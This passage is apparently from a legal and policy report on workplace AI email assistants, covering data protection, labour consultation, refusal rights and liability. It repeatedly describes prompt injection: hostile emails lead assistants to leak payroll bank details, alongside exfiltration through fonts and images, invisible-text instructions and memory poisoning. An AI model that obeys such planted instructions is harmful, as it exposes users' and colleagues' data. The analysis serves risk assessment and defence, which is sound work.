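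An employee writes that she starts cancer treatment on Monday and needs six weeks off. The GDPR forbids using health data unless one of a short list of extra conditions applies. One of these is carrying out duties under employment law, which covers recording the absence and paying sick pay. It probably does not cover repeating her diagnosis in a general inbox summary. The firm could label such messages so that Copilot can't use them, or take sick notes through a separate mailbox with the assistant switched off. US law has more gaps. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, excludes employment records that an employer holds as an employer. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires confidentiality mainly for medical information the employer asked for, and she volunteered hers.

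Suppose a customer writes, "Please do not let any AI read my emails." If the firm relies on legitimate interests, the GDPR gives the customer a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation. The firm must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the customer's interests, and saving the officer a few minutes is unlikely to be one. The firm therefore needs a way to exclude a single correspondent. Microsoft's planned rule against outside mail would exclude every other customer too, so a label on this customer's messages would fit better, though someone would have to remember to apply it. In Ohio, the firm could normally refuse the request, because one party's consent is enough. In California, the objection would at least make it hard to argue that the customer had agreed, but the customer would still have to show that an outside company had intercepted the message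 in transit.

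## Labour law: consultation, refusal and discipline

Unlike a customer, who can take their business elsewhere, a payroll officer who objects to AI may get a warning or lose their job for refusing to use the assistant. Three questions of labour law affect the officer's position: whether the employer must consult staff or get their agreement before the rollout, whether an employee may refuse to use the assistant, and whether the employer may use the assistant's records against staff.

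Legal systems differ most on consultation. Even where staff can collectively delay a rollout for months, an employee who refuses to take part usually has little protection.

### Germany: agreement before the rollout

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing a technical system designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts read "designed to" as "capable of", so the rule applies even if the employer doesn't intend to monitor anyone. Even the employers' association Südwesttextil advises its members, in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), that the rule covers any AI system that makes monitoring theoretically possible, and that AI systems therefore regularly need the council's agreement.

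A mailbox assistant easily meets this test because its logs show who used it and when. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the international law firm CMS, adds the example of Copilot's automatic meeting minutes, which record who said what.

If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can therefore delay a rollout and influence its terms, but it has no permanent veto. According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), it can also ask a labour court to halt a planned rollout or suspend a system already in use, and the employer must pay for any expert help it needs to evaluate the AI. A council elected after the assistant is introduced can still claim these rights.

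An agreement at the payroll officer's firm could set how long the firm keeps chats and who may open them, and bar managers from using query counts in appraisals. It could also require an employee representative to approve each search. That requirement would bind the firm, whereas management could change a voluntary policy on its own.

The best-known German ruling on generative AI went against the works council. An employer had published guidelines that allowed but did not require staff to use ChatGPT at work, and those who used it had to open private accounts (Loschelder, 2024). The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop this. In January 2024 the court refused because use was voluntary and took place only through the browser, according to Bird & Bird.

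A mandate would reverse most of those facts, since staff would have to use the assistant and do so through company accounts whose records the employer can search. The Hamburg ruling also gives employers a reason to avoid the safer option. An employer needs the works council's agreement for an approved tool, but it can avoid negotiating by sending staff to private accounts, where it has no contract with the vendor and no log to investigate after an attack. No later German court appears to have ruled on a mandatory mailbox assistant.

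German law may soon change. The governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI more quickly while respecting co-determination, and expects employers' associations and unions to propose how. The trade union federation DGB also wants new rules, but to ensure that employees benefit from the technology. In the federation's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), DGB chair Yasmin Fahimi says firms often introduce AI badly.

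### France: courts that suspend the tools

In France, a firm with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before it introduces new technology or makes an important change to working conditions. The employer may ignore the council's opinion, but it can't start using the technology while the consultation is under way. Several courts have enforced this rule by suspending AI tools.

A court in Nanterre, outside Paris, ordered the first suspension in February 2025. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* describes the dispute. The company had argued that it only needed to inform the works council. The council sued in June 2024, and management opened a consultation three months later. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that in July 2025 a court in Créteil suspended a press group's generative AI tools until the group's consultation ended.

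The next order from the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), shows why a mandate matters. CS Group, a software company with about 2,000 employees in France, planned to replace a program that stored employees' skills and generated CVs. The company argued that the two replacements were not new technology because the old program already used AI. The judge agreed that the old program used AI and that the replacements did not do substantially more.

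The company lost anyway because of how it planned to use them. Minutes of a meeting with the council showed that management had not presented the tools as optional and had called their adoption "inevitable". The tools would cover all staff instead of two business units, and their data would feed into annual appraisals for the first time. The judge ordered the company to open a consultation and suspend the rollout until it was complete. Each order carried a penalty of €500 per day of delay, starting a month after formal notice and running for up to 90 days.

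Twelve days later, a Paris court reached the opposite result on Copilot and annulled a works council's vote to appoint an expert. The employer was offering Copilot to volunteers in a four-month trial and had not yet decided whether to deploy it. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation*, the judge gave two independent reasons: a short voluntary trial did not require consultation, and the council's fears about lost jobs and more intense work were hypothetical. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

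The council had argued only that Copilot was an important change to working conditions. CMS thinks the council would also have lost if it had argued that Copilot was a new technology, because the tool had no identifiable effect on the work.

In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled in a case involving a specialist media company that had given its journalists an assistant for transcribing recordings, correcting text and suggesting headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court defined a "new" technology as one that is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. The assistant counted as new even though some journalists had already used AI on their own initiative. An employer therefore can't skip consultation by arguing that an approved assistant merely replaces AI tools that employees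 were already using without approval.

The appeal court also relied on the assistant's likely effect on the journalists' tasks, so its ruling does not cover every AI feature. A French employer can probably run a short voluntary trial of a mailbox assistant without consultation, but making the assistant compulsory for 500 people without consultation would be a large risk. None of these cases involved a compulsory mailbox assistant.

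### Britain: a proposed duty to consult

British employers have no general duty to consult staff about a new AI tool. They may have to do so on health and safety matters, and 2% of the workforce can request wider consultation arrangements. The Labour government had promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate over surveillance technology. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) consultation, which ran from 8 July to 30 September, asked whether to turn that promise into law and put forward three options:

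- **Option A:** a statutory code of practice. Breaking it would not be grounds for a claim, but if an employee won a related case, such as one for unfair dismissal, a tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25%.
- **Option B:** a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives, aiming for agreement but not requiring it.
- **Option C:** guidance with no legal force.

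The government said it had no settled preference and might do nothing. Its main practical objection to a legal duty was that existing consultation laws suit single events such as mass redundancies, whereas employers often introduce monitoring technology through pilots and updates. The same problem arises with mailbox assistants. Copilot, for example, gained the ability to send email in 2026, and a law would have to specify whether that change required a new consultation.

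It is also unclear whether the proposals would cover a mailbox assistant. They concern tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers, including their communications. An employer that counts each employee's queries is plainly doing this, but one that keeps logs only to investigate attacks could argue that it isn't monitoring its staff.

The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal and telecoms workers, strongly supports Option B. The union wants employers to consult before they finalise a purchase and to hand over their data protection and equality assessments, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026). It would accept a code only to supplement a legal duty. The union acknowledges that monitoring can help with safety and fraud prevention but says its members' experience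 has been overwhelmingly negative. On 30 October it reported that the government had still not said which option it preferred and warned that business would probably oppose a legal duty.

The union makes a good argument about timing. Once a firm has bought 500 licences and connected them to its mail, representatives can do little except ask for changes to the settings. But consulting on every update would exhaust both sides, so a workable duty to consult would have to apply only to important changes, such as a new power to send mail or a new use of the records.

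### The EU AI Act's duty to inform

The EU's AI Act adds a weaker right. Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a "high-risk" AI system at work, but not to consult them. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the high-risk obligations for employment systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Recital 92 leaves national consultation duties in place, so employers in France and Germany can't wait until then to involve their works councils.

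The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended for recruitment, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behaviour. An assistant that summarises the payroll officer's email for that officer does none of these, so it usually falls outside the list.

A tool that scores employees from their email would probably count as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, even if a manager makes the final decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that the test is whether the system materially influences employment decisions. The draft also counts freelancers and contractors as workers, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

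An employer that used Smart Reports to judge individuals, against Anthropic's rule, could bring the product under the Act's high-risk rules, and may then take on the heavier duties of the system's provider.

Usage quotas show a gap in these rules. MedTech Corp fined employees who kept missing its quota, but counting queries doesn't require AI, so the fines could be imposed without making the assistant high-risk. If the company had instead asked a language model which employees' queries were worthless and fined those people, the model would have been evaluating their behaviour.

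### The United States: bargaining for some, notice for a few

Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. No federal law requires an employer to consult non-union staff about an AI tool. According to RTÉ's article on Meta's recording of its US employees, a similar tool in Ireland would clearly fall within the AI Act's high-risk category.

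An employer whose staff have a union must bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this duty, held that it covered hidden cameras in the workplace. The same reasoning would almost certainly cover a quota for using the assistant, backed by fines or dismissal. It is less clear whether the duty covers an assistant that staff may ignore. The employer must bargain in good faith but doesn't have to reach agreement, and can usually impose its final offer once talks are deadlocked. The union may already have signed a contract that leaves such decisions to management.

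Federal law also protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. If two payroll clerks complain to each other in the company chat that the assistant's quota is absurd, the employer can't lawfully dismiss them for it, even if it found the messages during a legitimate search. The protection doesn't cover supervisors or purely personal grievances.

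In 2022 the Board's general counsel, its chief prosecutor, proposed a stronger rule that would have presumed monitoring unlawful if it tended to discourage protected activity. The acting general counsel withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

State laws on AI at work mostly concern decisions about people. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. Since October 2025, California's regulations have applied its employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. That month, the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. None of these measures would let the payroll officer refuse an assistant that summarises email.

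### When the records become evidence

An employer may want to use an employee's query count as evidence that they ignored the mandate to use the assistant, and the text of their chats as evidence of other misconduct, such as leaking a customer list.

Consultation rules restrict both kinds in Germany and France, but they don't always keep the records out of court. In 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court allowed an employer to rely on openly made video recordings of a worker accused of leaving before a shift, although a works agreement restricted the use of the footage. The same year, France's highest civil court held that judges may admit even unfairly obtained evidence if a party cannot prove its case without it and the intrusion is proportionate. A works council might therefore get an assistant suspended, while an employee still loses a dismissal case because of evidence from the assistant's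 log.

British tribunals look at whether the employer had a fair reason and followed a fair process. The two BT employees in Dundee won their cases even though the company had their Teams messages. In the United States, an employer can generally discipline or dismiss an at-will employee over what it finds, unless it is punishing protected activity or discriminating.

An assistant's log can also be misleading. If the fake supplier's hidden instruction makes the assistant email bank details to a stranger, the log may show the message leaving the officer's account during the officer's session. A fair investigation has to establish whether the officer requested or approved the message before anyone discusses discipline. Whether the officer could be liable for the loss is a separate question.

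### Four employees who refuse

Employees must normally follow lawful and reasonable instructions about how to do their jobs, and the employer ordinarily decides which software they use. But in Germany, according to Covington, if an employer introduces an assistant without the works council's required consent, a court may find that staff did not have to follow instructions based on it. An employee in Germany who wants to refuse should therefore first ask whether the council has agreed.

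No court in Germany, France, Britain or the United States appears to have ruled on an employee's refusal to use a mailbox assistant, so the cases below rest on general rules. Rulings may be slow because, as RTÉ notes, most workers can't afford to be the test case.

**The objector.** An accounts clerk refuses to use the assistant because he believes that AI destroys jobs. His case is the weakest of the four. In Germany, France and Britain, the employer would normally have to justify dismissing him, and a conversation or a warning would be a more proportionate first step. But if he kept refusing after several warnings, he would probably lose a challenge to his dismissal.

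British law also prohibits discrimination against people for some philosophical beliefs, and in 2009 an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief about climate change could qualify. A deeply held belief about AI might qualify too, though the employer could still try to justify applying the same rule to everyone. American federal law requires employers to accommodate religious objections unless doing so would place a substantial burden on the business, but it does not similarly protect political or economic objections.

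A legal secretary handles mail between lawyers and their clients and fears that the assistant will expose it. This is a stronger objection because the secretary can cite a duty of confidentiality and asks only to exclude one mailbox. Some American states protect employees who refuse to break the law, which would help if using the assistant were clearly illegal. It probably isn't if a business contract promises confidentiality and bars training on the text.

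Legal privilege in a company's own legal department generally belongs to the company, so management can decide to accept the risk of letting an AI assistant read the email. In a law firm, it belongs to the clients, and the firm can't waive it for them just to meet a target for using the assistant. Before connecting a mailbox, a law firm secretary has good grounds to ask for written confirmation that the firm has checked its duties to clients.

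A warehouse worker who is a union representative receives messages from members about their grievances, and doesn't want those messages in a system that the employer can search. All four countries forbid employers to punish people for legitimate union work, and France requires a labour inspector's permission to dismiss a staff representative. Spying on union activity can also break American law.

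These rules protect the representative's union work, but they don't excuse the representative from using the assistant for stock orders. The sensible solution is a separate mailbox without the assistant, preferably one the employer doesn't run. In the United States the representative may need an outside mailbox, because the Board decided in 2019 that employers may generally stop staff from using company email for union business, as long as they don't single out unions.

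**The employee who knows about a flaw.** Suppose researchers publish an attack on the firm's assistant before the vendor has fixed the flaw, and the payroll officer refuses to use the assistant until the vendor fixes it. This is the most reasonable of the four refusals because it is temporary, rests on a fact the employer can check, and protects other people's bank details.

The usual right to stop dangerous work is a poor basis for refusing to use the assistant. In France and Britain it covers serious and imminent danger to people's health or safety, and stolen data rarely meets that test. A German employee doesn't have to follow an unreasonable instruction, but bears the risk that a court later finds it reasonable. An employer could argue that it had already removed the assistant's permission to send email and closed its web channels, so the published attack would no longer work.

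The officer has better protection for reporting the flaw than for refusing to work with it. European and British whistleblowing laws can cover a report that the firm is likely to breach its data protection duties, including a report to the employer itself. The officer could report the flaw in writing, ask the firm to switch the assistant off for the payroll mailbox, and offer to do the same work by hand. An employer that then dismissed the officer would have to justify using an assistant with a known security flaw for payroll. In most American states the officer would have much less protection, unless several colleagues raised the problem together as a concern about their own working conditions. Even then, complaining together about the assistant is safer than jointly refusing to use it, because American law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work but refuse one part of the job.

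## Who is responsible when an assistant obeys a hostile email

Suppose the payroll officer keeps using the assistant, and the hidden line in the fake supplier's message works. The assistant looks up 500 employees' bank details and emails them to a stranger. When the finance director asks who is responsible, the answer depends on which of five things the director means:

1. **Causing the harm:** whose acts or omissions led to the leak?
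2. **The duty to prevent it:** who should have taken precautions?
3. **Contractual allocation:** who agreed to bear the loss?
4. **Liability to victims:** whom can the 500 employees make pay?
5. **Discipline at work:** may the employer punish the officer?

The officer helped cause the leak by asking for a summary but breached no duty in doing so. The vendor and the employer can agree by contract how to share a loss, but their contract can't stop a colleague whose details leaked from suing either of them, because the colleague never signed it.

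The attacker is responsible in every sense except the contractual and disciplinary ones. Victims could sue the attacker for everything they lost, but firms rarely find the attacker, so the dispute is usually among the assistant's vendor, the developer of its model, the employer and the employee. It can also include the owner of an email account that the attacker hijacked to send the message. The vendor and the developer are often the same company, but Copilot can use Anthropic's models, and a firm that buys Copilot may have no contract with Anthropic.

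### What the vendors' terms say

The Workspace terms that Google (2026) updated in October contain the most explicit clause, which makes the customer "solely responsible" for any action by an AI agent, including a failure to act. Some features prompt a person for confirmation by default, and a customer that disables this safeguard also takes on any resulting liability.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the customer responsible for what agents do and share on its behalf, and for supervising them as closely as the task requires. The clause on connected apps makes customers responsible for "the actions you take using Apps". A firm could argue that an action triggered by a stranger's email was not one it took, but under the same clause, customers use apps at their own risk.

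Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a general rule that the customer is responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also decide where a person should review Claude's output.

Microsoft's terms for online services make the customer responsible for any agent it creates. This covers a payroll agent that the firm built, but does not obviously cover Copilot's built-in features. Microsoft's customer agreement also makes the customer responsible for any use that breaks the agreement, but an officer who asks for a summary has not broken it. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions to the terms on responsible use of AI since May. The terms in force when a firm buys or renews a subscription normally last for the whole subscription, but a new feature, such as sending email, can bring new terms.

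The table also draws on Google's (2023) main Workspace agreement, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| Vendor | Who answers for an agent's actions | What the terms exclude | Limit on the vendor's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The customer, for agents it creates | Copyright protection, if the customer disabled safety systems | Set in the customer's licensing agreement |
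| Google | The customer, for any action or omission | Indirect losses, and claims over customers' own or third-party agents | 12 months' fees, and at most $25,000 for test features |
| OpenAI | The customer, for actions and shared content | Indirect losses, with exceptions | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | The customer, for all account activity | Indirect losses, including lost data | 12 months' fees, and at most $1,000 for beta features |

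If the firm pays $25 a month for each of 500 employees, a liability limit of 12 months' fees comes to $150,000. A leak that costs the firm $400,000 would leave it at least $250,000 short, even if it proved that the vendor was at fault. Anthropic's limit, for example, expressly applies to negligence. The firm could recover even less, because the parties may disagree about whether the cost of warning employees is a direct loss.

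The 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement was more generous. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a customer could claim indirect losses, up to the cap, if OpenAI broke its security commitments. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a new version took effect on 1 January 2026. A customer should check whether it keeps these exceptions.

Google and Anthropic promise to defend customers only against intellectual property claims. If someone sues over leaked bank details, the firm could instead have to defend the vendor. Google's agreement makes the customer cover lawsuits that arise from "Customer Data", which includes data the customer receives, so the fake supplier's email counts as the firm's data. This obligation has no cap, but it doesn't apply to the extent that Google's breach of the agreement led to the claim. Anthropic has a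 similar clause for claims related to data the customer provides.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and courts don't enforce every clause. California law, for example, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful harm, and German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses.

### A flaw to patch or a risk to accept

Vendors treat prompt injection partly as a flaw to fix and partly as a risk for the customer to bear. When Johann Rehberger reported an attack that made Copilot leak email through a web font, Microsoft confirmed it, assigned it a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and paid him a reward, according to Embrace The Red. Microsoft then fixed that method of attack, but the model still tended to obey text in emails, and vendors' terms leave much of that risk with the customer.

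Security researchers and vendors don't always agree that a particular attack is a flaw. In 2025 the security company FireTail reported that Google's Gemini followed instructions written in invisible characters. Google declined to treat this as a security bug and called it social engineering, meaning a trick played on the user. The two are hard to tell apart because a hostile instruction can be worded just like a finance director's genuine request for overtime totals.

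A catalogued flaw gives a victim something specific to point to in court. It would be harder to argue that an assistant is faulty because it sometimes obeys strangers, since every vendor's product has that weakness to some degree. A vendor might also cite its test results, but these may not cover the attack that occurred. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by nine features, such as whether the text is hidden and whether the source is trusted. Together, the nine benchmarks it examined had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of these features. Several of the researchers work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports like Rehberger's.

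### What the employer owes under European data protection law

Under the GDPR, the payroll officer's employer is the controller and must protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. The vendor, as processor, has its own security duty. The GDPR doesn't require either to prevent every attack.

The leak is a personal data breach even though nobody broke into a computer, because the definition covers any security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure. The employer must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the affected employees without undue delay if the risk to them is high, which it probably is when a thief has their bank details. A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the employer without undue delay.

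Employees can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR, including distress. In 2023, after hackers exposed the data of millions of people held by Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's top court ruled that a successful attack does not prove that security was inadequate. It also held that the controller (here, the employer) must prove its security was adequate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. In 2024, in a case against the legal database company juris, it held that a controller can't escape liability just by blaming someone who acted under its authority. The employer therefore can't defeat its employees' claims just by showing that the payroll officer was careless.

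Individual awards may be small. In a 2024 case about Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be enough compensation for losing control of one's data. At that rate, the firm would owe its 500 employees €50,000 in total, plus any money the thief took from them.

A vendor is liable to the employees if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or ignored the employer's lawful instructions. If the employer and the vendor are both responsible, an employee can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. A liability cap in the contract between them doesn't bind the employee, but it may limit what the employer recovers from the vendor. OpenAI (2025), for instance, makes its data processing addendum part of the services agreement, so a firm has to read the two together.

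These rules are settled, but no court appears to have decided whether a vendor breaches its security duty by selling an assistant that can obey a stranger's email. A court would probably look at specific failures, such as leaving open an outbound channel the vendor already knew about.

### Negligence in the United States and England

In common-law countries, a victim can also sue for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The attacker's crime doesn't automatically excuse a careless defendant if the crime was foreseeable.

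By late 2026, an employer could hardly call this attack unforeseeable. Chang and colleagues write that prompt injection is widely considered the top security threat to AI agents. The law firm Steptoe has warned companies about it and advised them to consider written policies, staff training and a new security assessment.

Whether the employer owes a duty is less certain. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the data of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that stores employees' data on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. Courts in some other states have rejected similar claims, often because the loss was purely financial. In England, the High Court dismissed a negligence claim over a hack in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) because data protection law already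 covered the matter.

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who leaked the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. A payroll officer who sends a draft that the assistant wrote in obedience to a hostile email is trying to do their job, so the employer couldn't use the same defence.

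Software can't be negligent in law, so a victim has to show that a person or company was careless in designing, choosing, configuring or supervising it.

### Can the assistant's message bind the firm?

Suppose the hidden line makes the assistant order 20,000 brochures from the firm's actual printing company, which knows nothing about the attack. Does the firm have to pay?

Under what lawyers call apparent authority, an employee can commit a firm to a contract without permission if the firm has given the other side good reason to believe that the employee has authority. The printer sees a message from the officer's address and can't see the assistant's settings, so a private rule against placing orders would not protect the firm. The printer's belief might still be unreasonable if payroll officers don't normally buy brochures.

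Software is not an agent under the law of agency, which was written for people, but it can still form contracts under US law. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated programs to form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. A federal statute also recognises such contracts, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

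Neither statute specifies whether an action caused by a stranger's hidden text is still the firm's own. The firm could compare the order to a forged letter. The printer could reply that the firm chose the assistant and gave it the power to send. The printer seems to have the better argument, because only the firm could have limited what the assistant could do, but this is an inference. The printer's case would be much stronger if the officer had approved the order without reading it, since people are generally bound by documents they sign unread. The attacker could not enforce any agreement obtained this way.

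*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited on this question. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

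The ruling supports the view that a firm is responsible for its software's statements. But it concerned careless misinformation rather than an unwanted contract, and no outsider had manipulated the chatbot. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal also don't bind other courts.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. A model's developer could be liable as the maker of a component. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

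The directive would still do little for the payroll officer's firm or colleagues. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive doesn't cover data that someone uses for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. In any case, the thief copied the bank details without destroying or corrupting them. Under the directive's preamble, a purely financial loss or a privacy violation doesn't trigger liability by itself.

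An employee who developed a diagnosed psychological illness because of the leak might have a claim, because such an illness counts as injury under the directive. Nobody has tested that argument in court. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so most other claims depend on national law and the GDPR.

### Can the employer make the employee pay?

An employer that has compensated its staff may want to recover the money from the payroll officer. Most of the legal systems discussed here make this difficult:

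- **Germany:** an employee pays nothing for slight negligence and a share for ordinary negligence. Gross negligence can mean paying the full loss, though courts may reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's pay. The employer must prove fault.
- **France:** an employee is liable to the employer only for a fault committed with intent to harm it. Employers also can't impose fines as a punishment.
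- **England:** in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a careless employee, but employers rarely try this. Deducting the money from wages generally requires a contract term or written consent given in advance.
- **United States:** California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, and does not let them deduct the cost of ordinary carelessness from wages. Some other states allow deductions, though federal law generally prevents them from reducing pay below the minimum wage.

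These rules are settled, but courts have not yet applied them to an employee whose assistant obeyed a hostile email. Asking for a summary should not count as negligence, though approving a strange payment without reading it might.

A French employer that couldn't recover any money from the officer could still issue a disciplinary warning for ignoring a rule to check payments. But the records of what happened may be incomplete. Embrace The Red notes that, as of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation said changes to Copilot's long-term memory weren't recorded in the audit log. An instruction planted in that memory could affect a later session without leaving an obvious trace of its origin.

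Employees who use a personal Claude account for work email have less protection, because they have accepted Anthropic's consumer terms, which make the individual user responsible for all of Claude's actions.

### Who could prevent the harm at the least cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a related test for negligence. It compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Few precautions prevent every loss, so the version here adds *r*, the share of the expected loss that the precaution prevents. A precaution is worth taking if

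*B* < *r* × *P* × *L*

If the payroll mailbox has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare precautions.

An employee who properly reads 20 drafts a day, at a minute each, spends about 73 hours a year on it. At $50 an hour this costs roughly $3,700, so reading drafts would have to prevent 37% of the expected loss to be worthwhile for security alone. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The employee may be better at spotting a strange email, and reading drafts also catches ordinary mistakes, but it cannot stop an attack that sends data through an image address.

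The employer can withhold the assistant's permission to send. If that takes the officer an extra five seconds on each of 20 messages a day, it adds up to about six hours a year, or $300. The restriction would be worthwhile even if it prevented only 3% of the expected loss. The employer also knows which mailboxes hold bank details and can keep the assistant out of them.

The vendor can close an outbound channel for every customer at once. If this costs $1 million and the vendor has 10,000 business customers, that is $100 per customer. Customers can't fix the vendor's code, and they usually learn about a flaw long after the vendor does.

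On this argument, the vendor should bear losses caused by flaws in its filters and isolated environments, and the employer should bear losses caused by giving the assistant more access than the job needs. Many attacks depend on both, so a court would have to divide the loss. The contracts described above put most of the loss on the employer, whatever the cause.

Vendors can reasonably reply that if they had to pay for every leak, they would charge more or remove useful features, and that a firm might prefer a cheaper assistant and its own insurance. Businesses are free to make that bargain, but an employer can price the risk only if it knows how often attacks succeed against the product it uses, and vendors publish little about this. The 500 employees had no part in the bargain, so their claim to compensation shouldn't depend on who could have prevented the leak most cheaply.

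A mandate further weakens the case against the payroll officer. The employer chose the product and its permissions, benefits from the officer's faster work, and has taken away the officer's simplest precaution, which was not to use the assistant. A usage target also gives the officer more drafts to check. This argument is weaker if the assistant was merely on by default and easy to turn off. Even a mandate doesn't excuse everything, because requiring staff to use an assistant is not telling them to approve payments unread. An employee who secretly installs a banned agent is in a much weaker position.

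### Four changes to the payroll example

The general rules above are settled, but how a court would apply them to these four cases is an inference.

The hidden line makes the assistant draft a request for the accounts department to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The officer approves the draft without reading it, and the firm loses €40,000. The vendor can say that its confirmation step worked. The bank will often owe nothing because the firm authorised the payment. Britain's reimbursement scheme for this kind of fraud covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, but not a firm with 500 employees. A German court might make the officer pay a share of the loss. That share should be smaller if the preview hid the account number, or if the accounts department skipped a phone call to the supplier that would have exposed the fraud.

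Suppose instead that the employer had switched off a filter because it kept quarantining genuine invoices. The employer would then find it harder to prove that its security was adequate, though it might succeed if it had replaced the filter with another measure, such as withholding permission to send. It could also argue that the filter would have missed the message anyway. Google's clause on disabled safeguards covers only steps that require a person's confirmation, so it wouldn't settle a dispute about a mail filter. The officer had no say in the decision and should bear none of the loss.

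**The vendor knew of the flaw.** Microsoft received Rehberger's report on 16 October 2025, confirmed the attack on 12 November and completed the fix on 5 March 2026, according to Embrace The Red. If an attacker had used the flaw in January, Microsoft would have known about it for about two months, and customers could not have known. The employer would then have a good argument that the vendor should pay. The vendor could answer that a fix takes time and that an early announcement would have helped attackers. A court might then ask why it didn't switch off the feature in the meantime, as Superhuman did within days of PromptArmor's report. Even if the employer won, the contractual cap might apply unless the delay amounted to gross negligence or worse. Once a flaw is public, the employer must also act on it.

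In the last case, the hostile email comes from a colleague's hijacked account. As with the warehouse supervisor's message, defences against outside mail may not catch it. The payroll officer has even less reason to be suspicious than with a stranger's message. The colleague is a victim too, and is at fault only if careless, for instance by giving away a password. The employer is responsible for securing the account, so failing to require a second login step would count against it.

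If the hijacked account belongs to a real supplier, the supplier and the paying firm may blame each other for a misdirected payment. American courts have dealt with such disputes in frauds that didn't involve AI. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), thieves had broken into email accounts on both sides of a sale, and a federal court in Florida made the buyer, which had the better chance of noticing the fraud, bear the loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a thief had taken over the seller's email account and collected more than $700,000 from the buyer. An appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether either side had failed to take ordinary care. Under this approach, the payroll officer's firm would probably bear more of the loss if it had paid into a new account without phoning the supplier, and less if the supplier had ignored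 signs of a break-in.

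## What counts as an incident, and what the record shows

The theft from the payroll mailbox is an invented example. A firm deciding how much to spend on preventing such thefts will want to know how often they happen. Headlines are a poor guide because they use the same words for very different events. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". But security researchers had built the three attacks and reported them to Microsoft, and they knew of no real victims.

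### Four classes of event

Most reports about workplace assistants describe one of four things:

1. A demonstrated flaw: researchers show that an attack works, normally on their own accounts.
2. A control failure: a protective rule or setting stops working, without an attacker.
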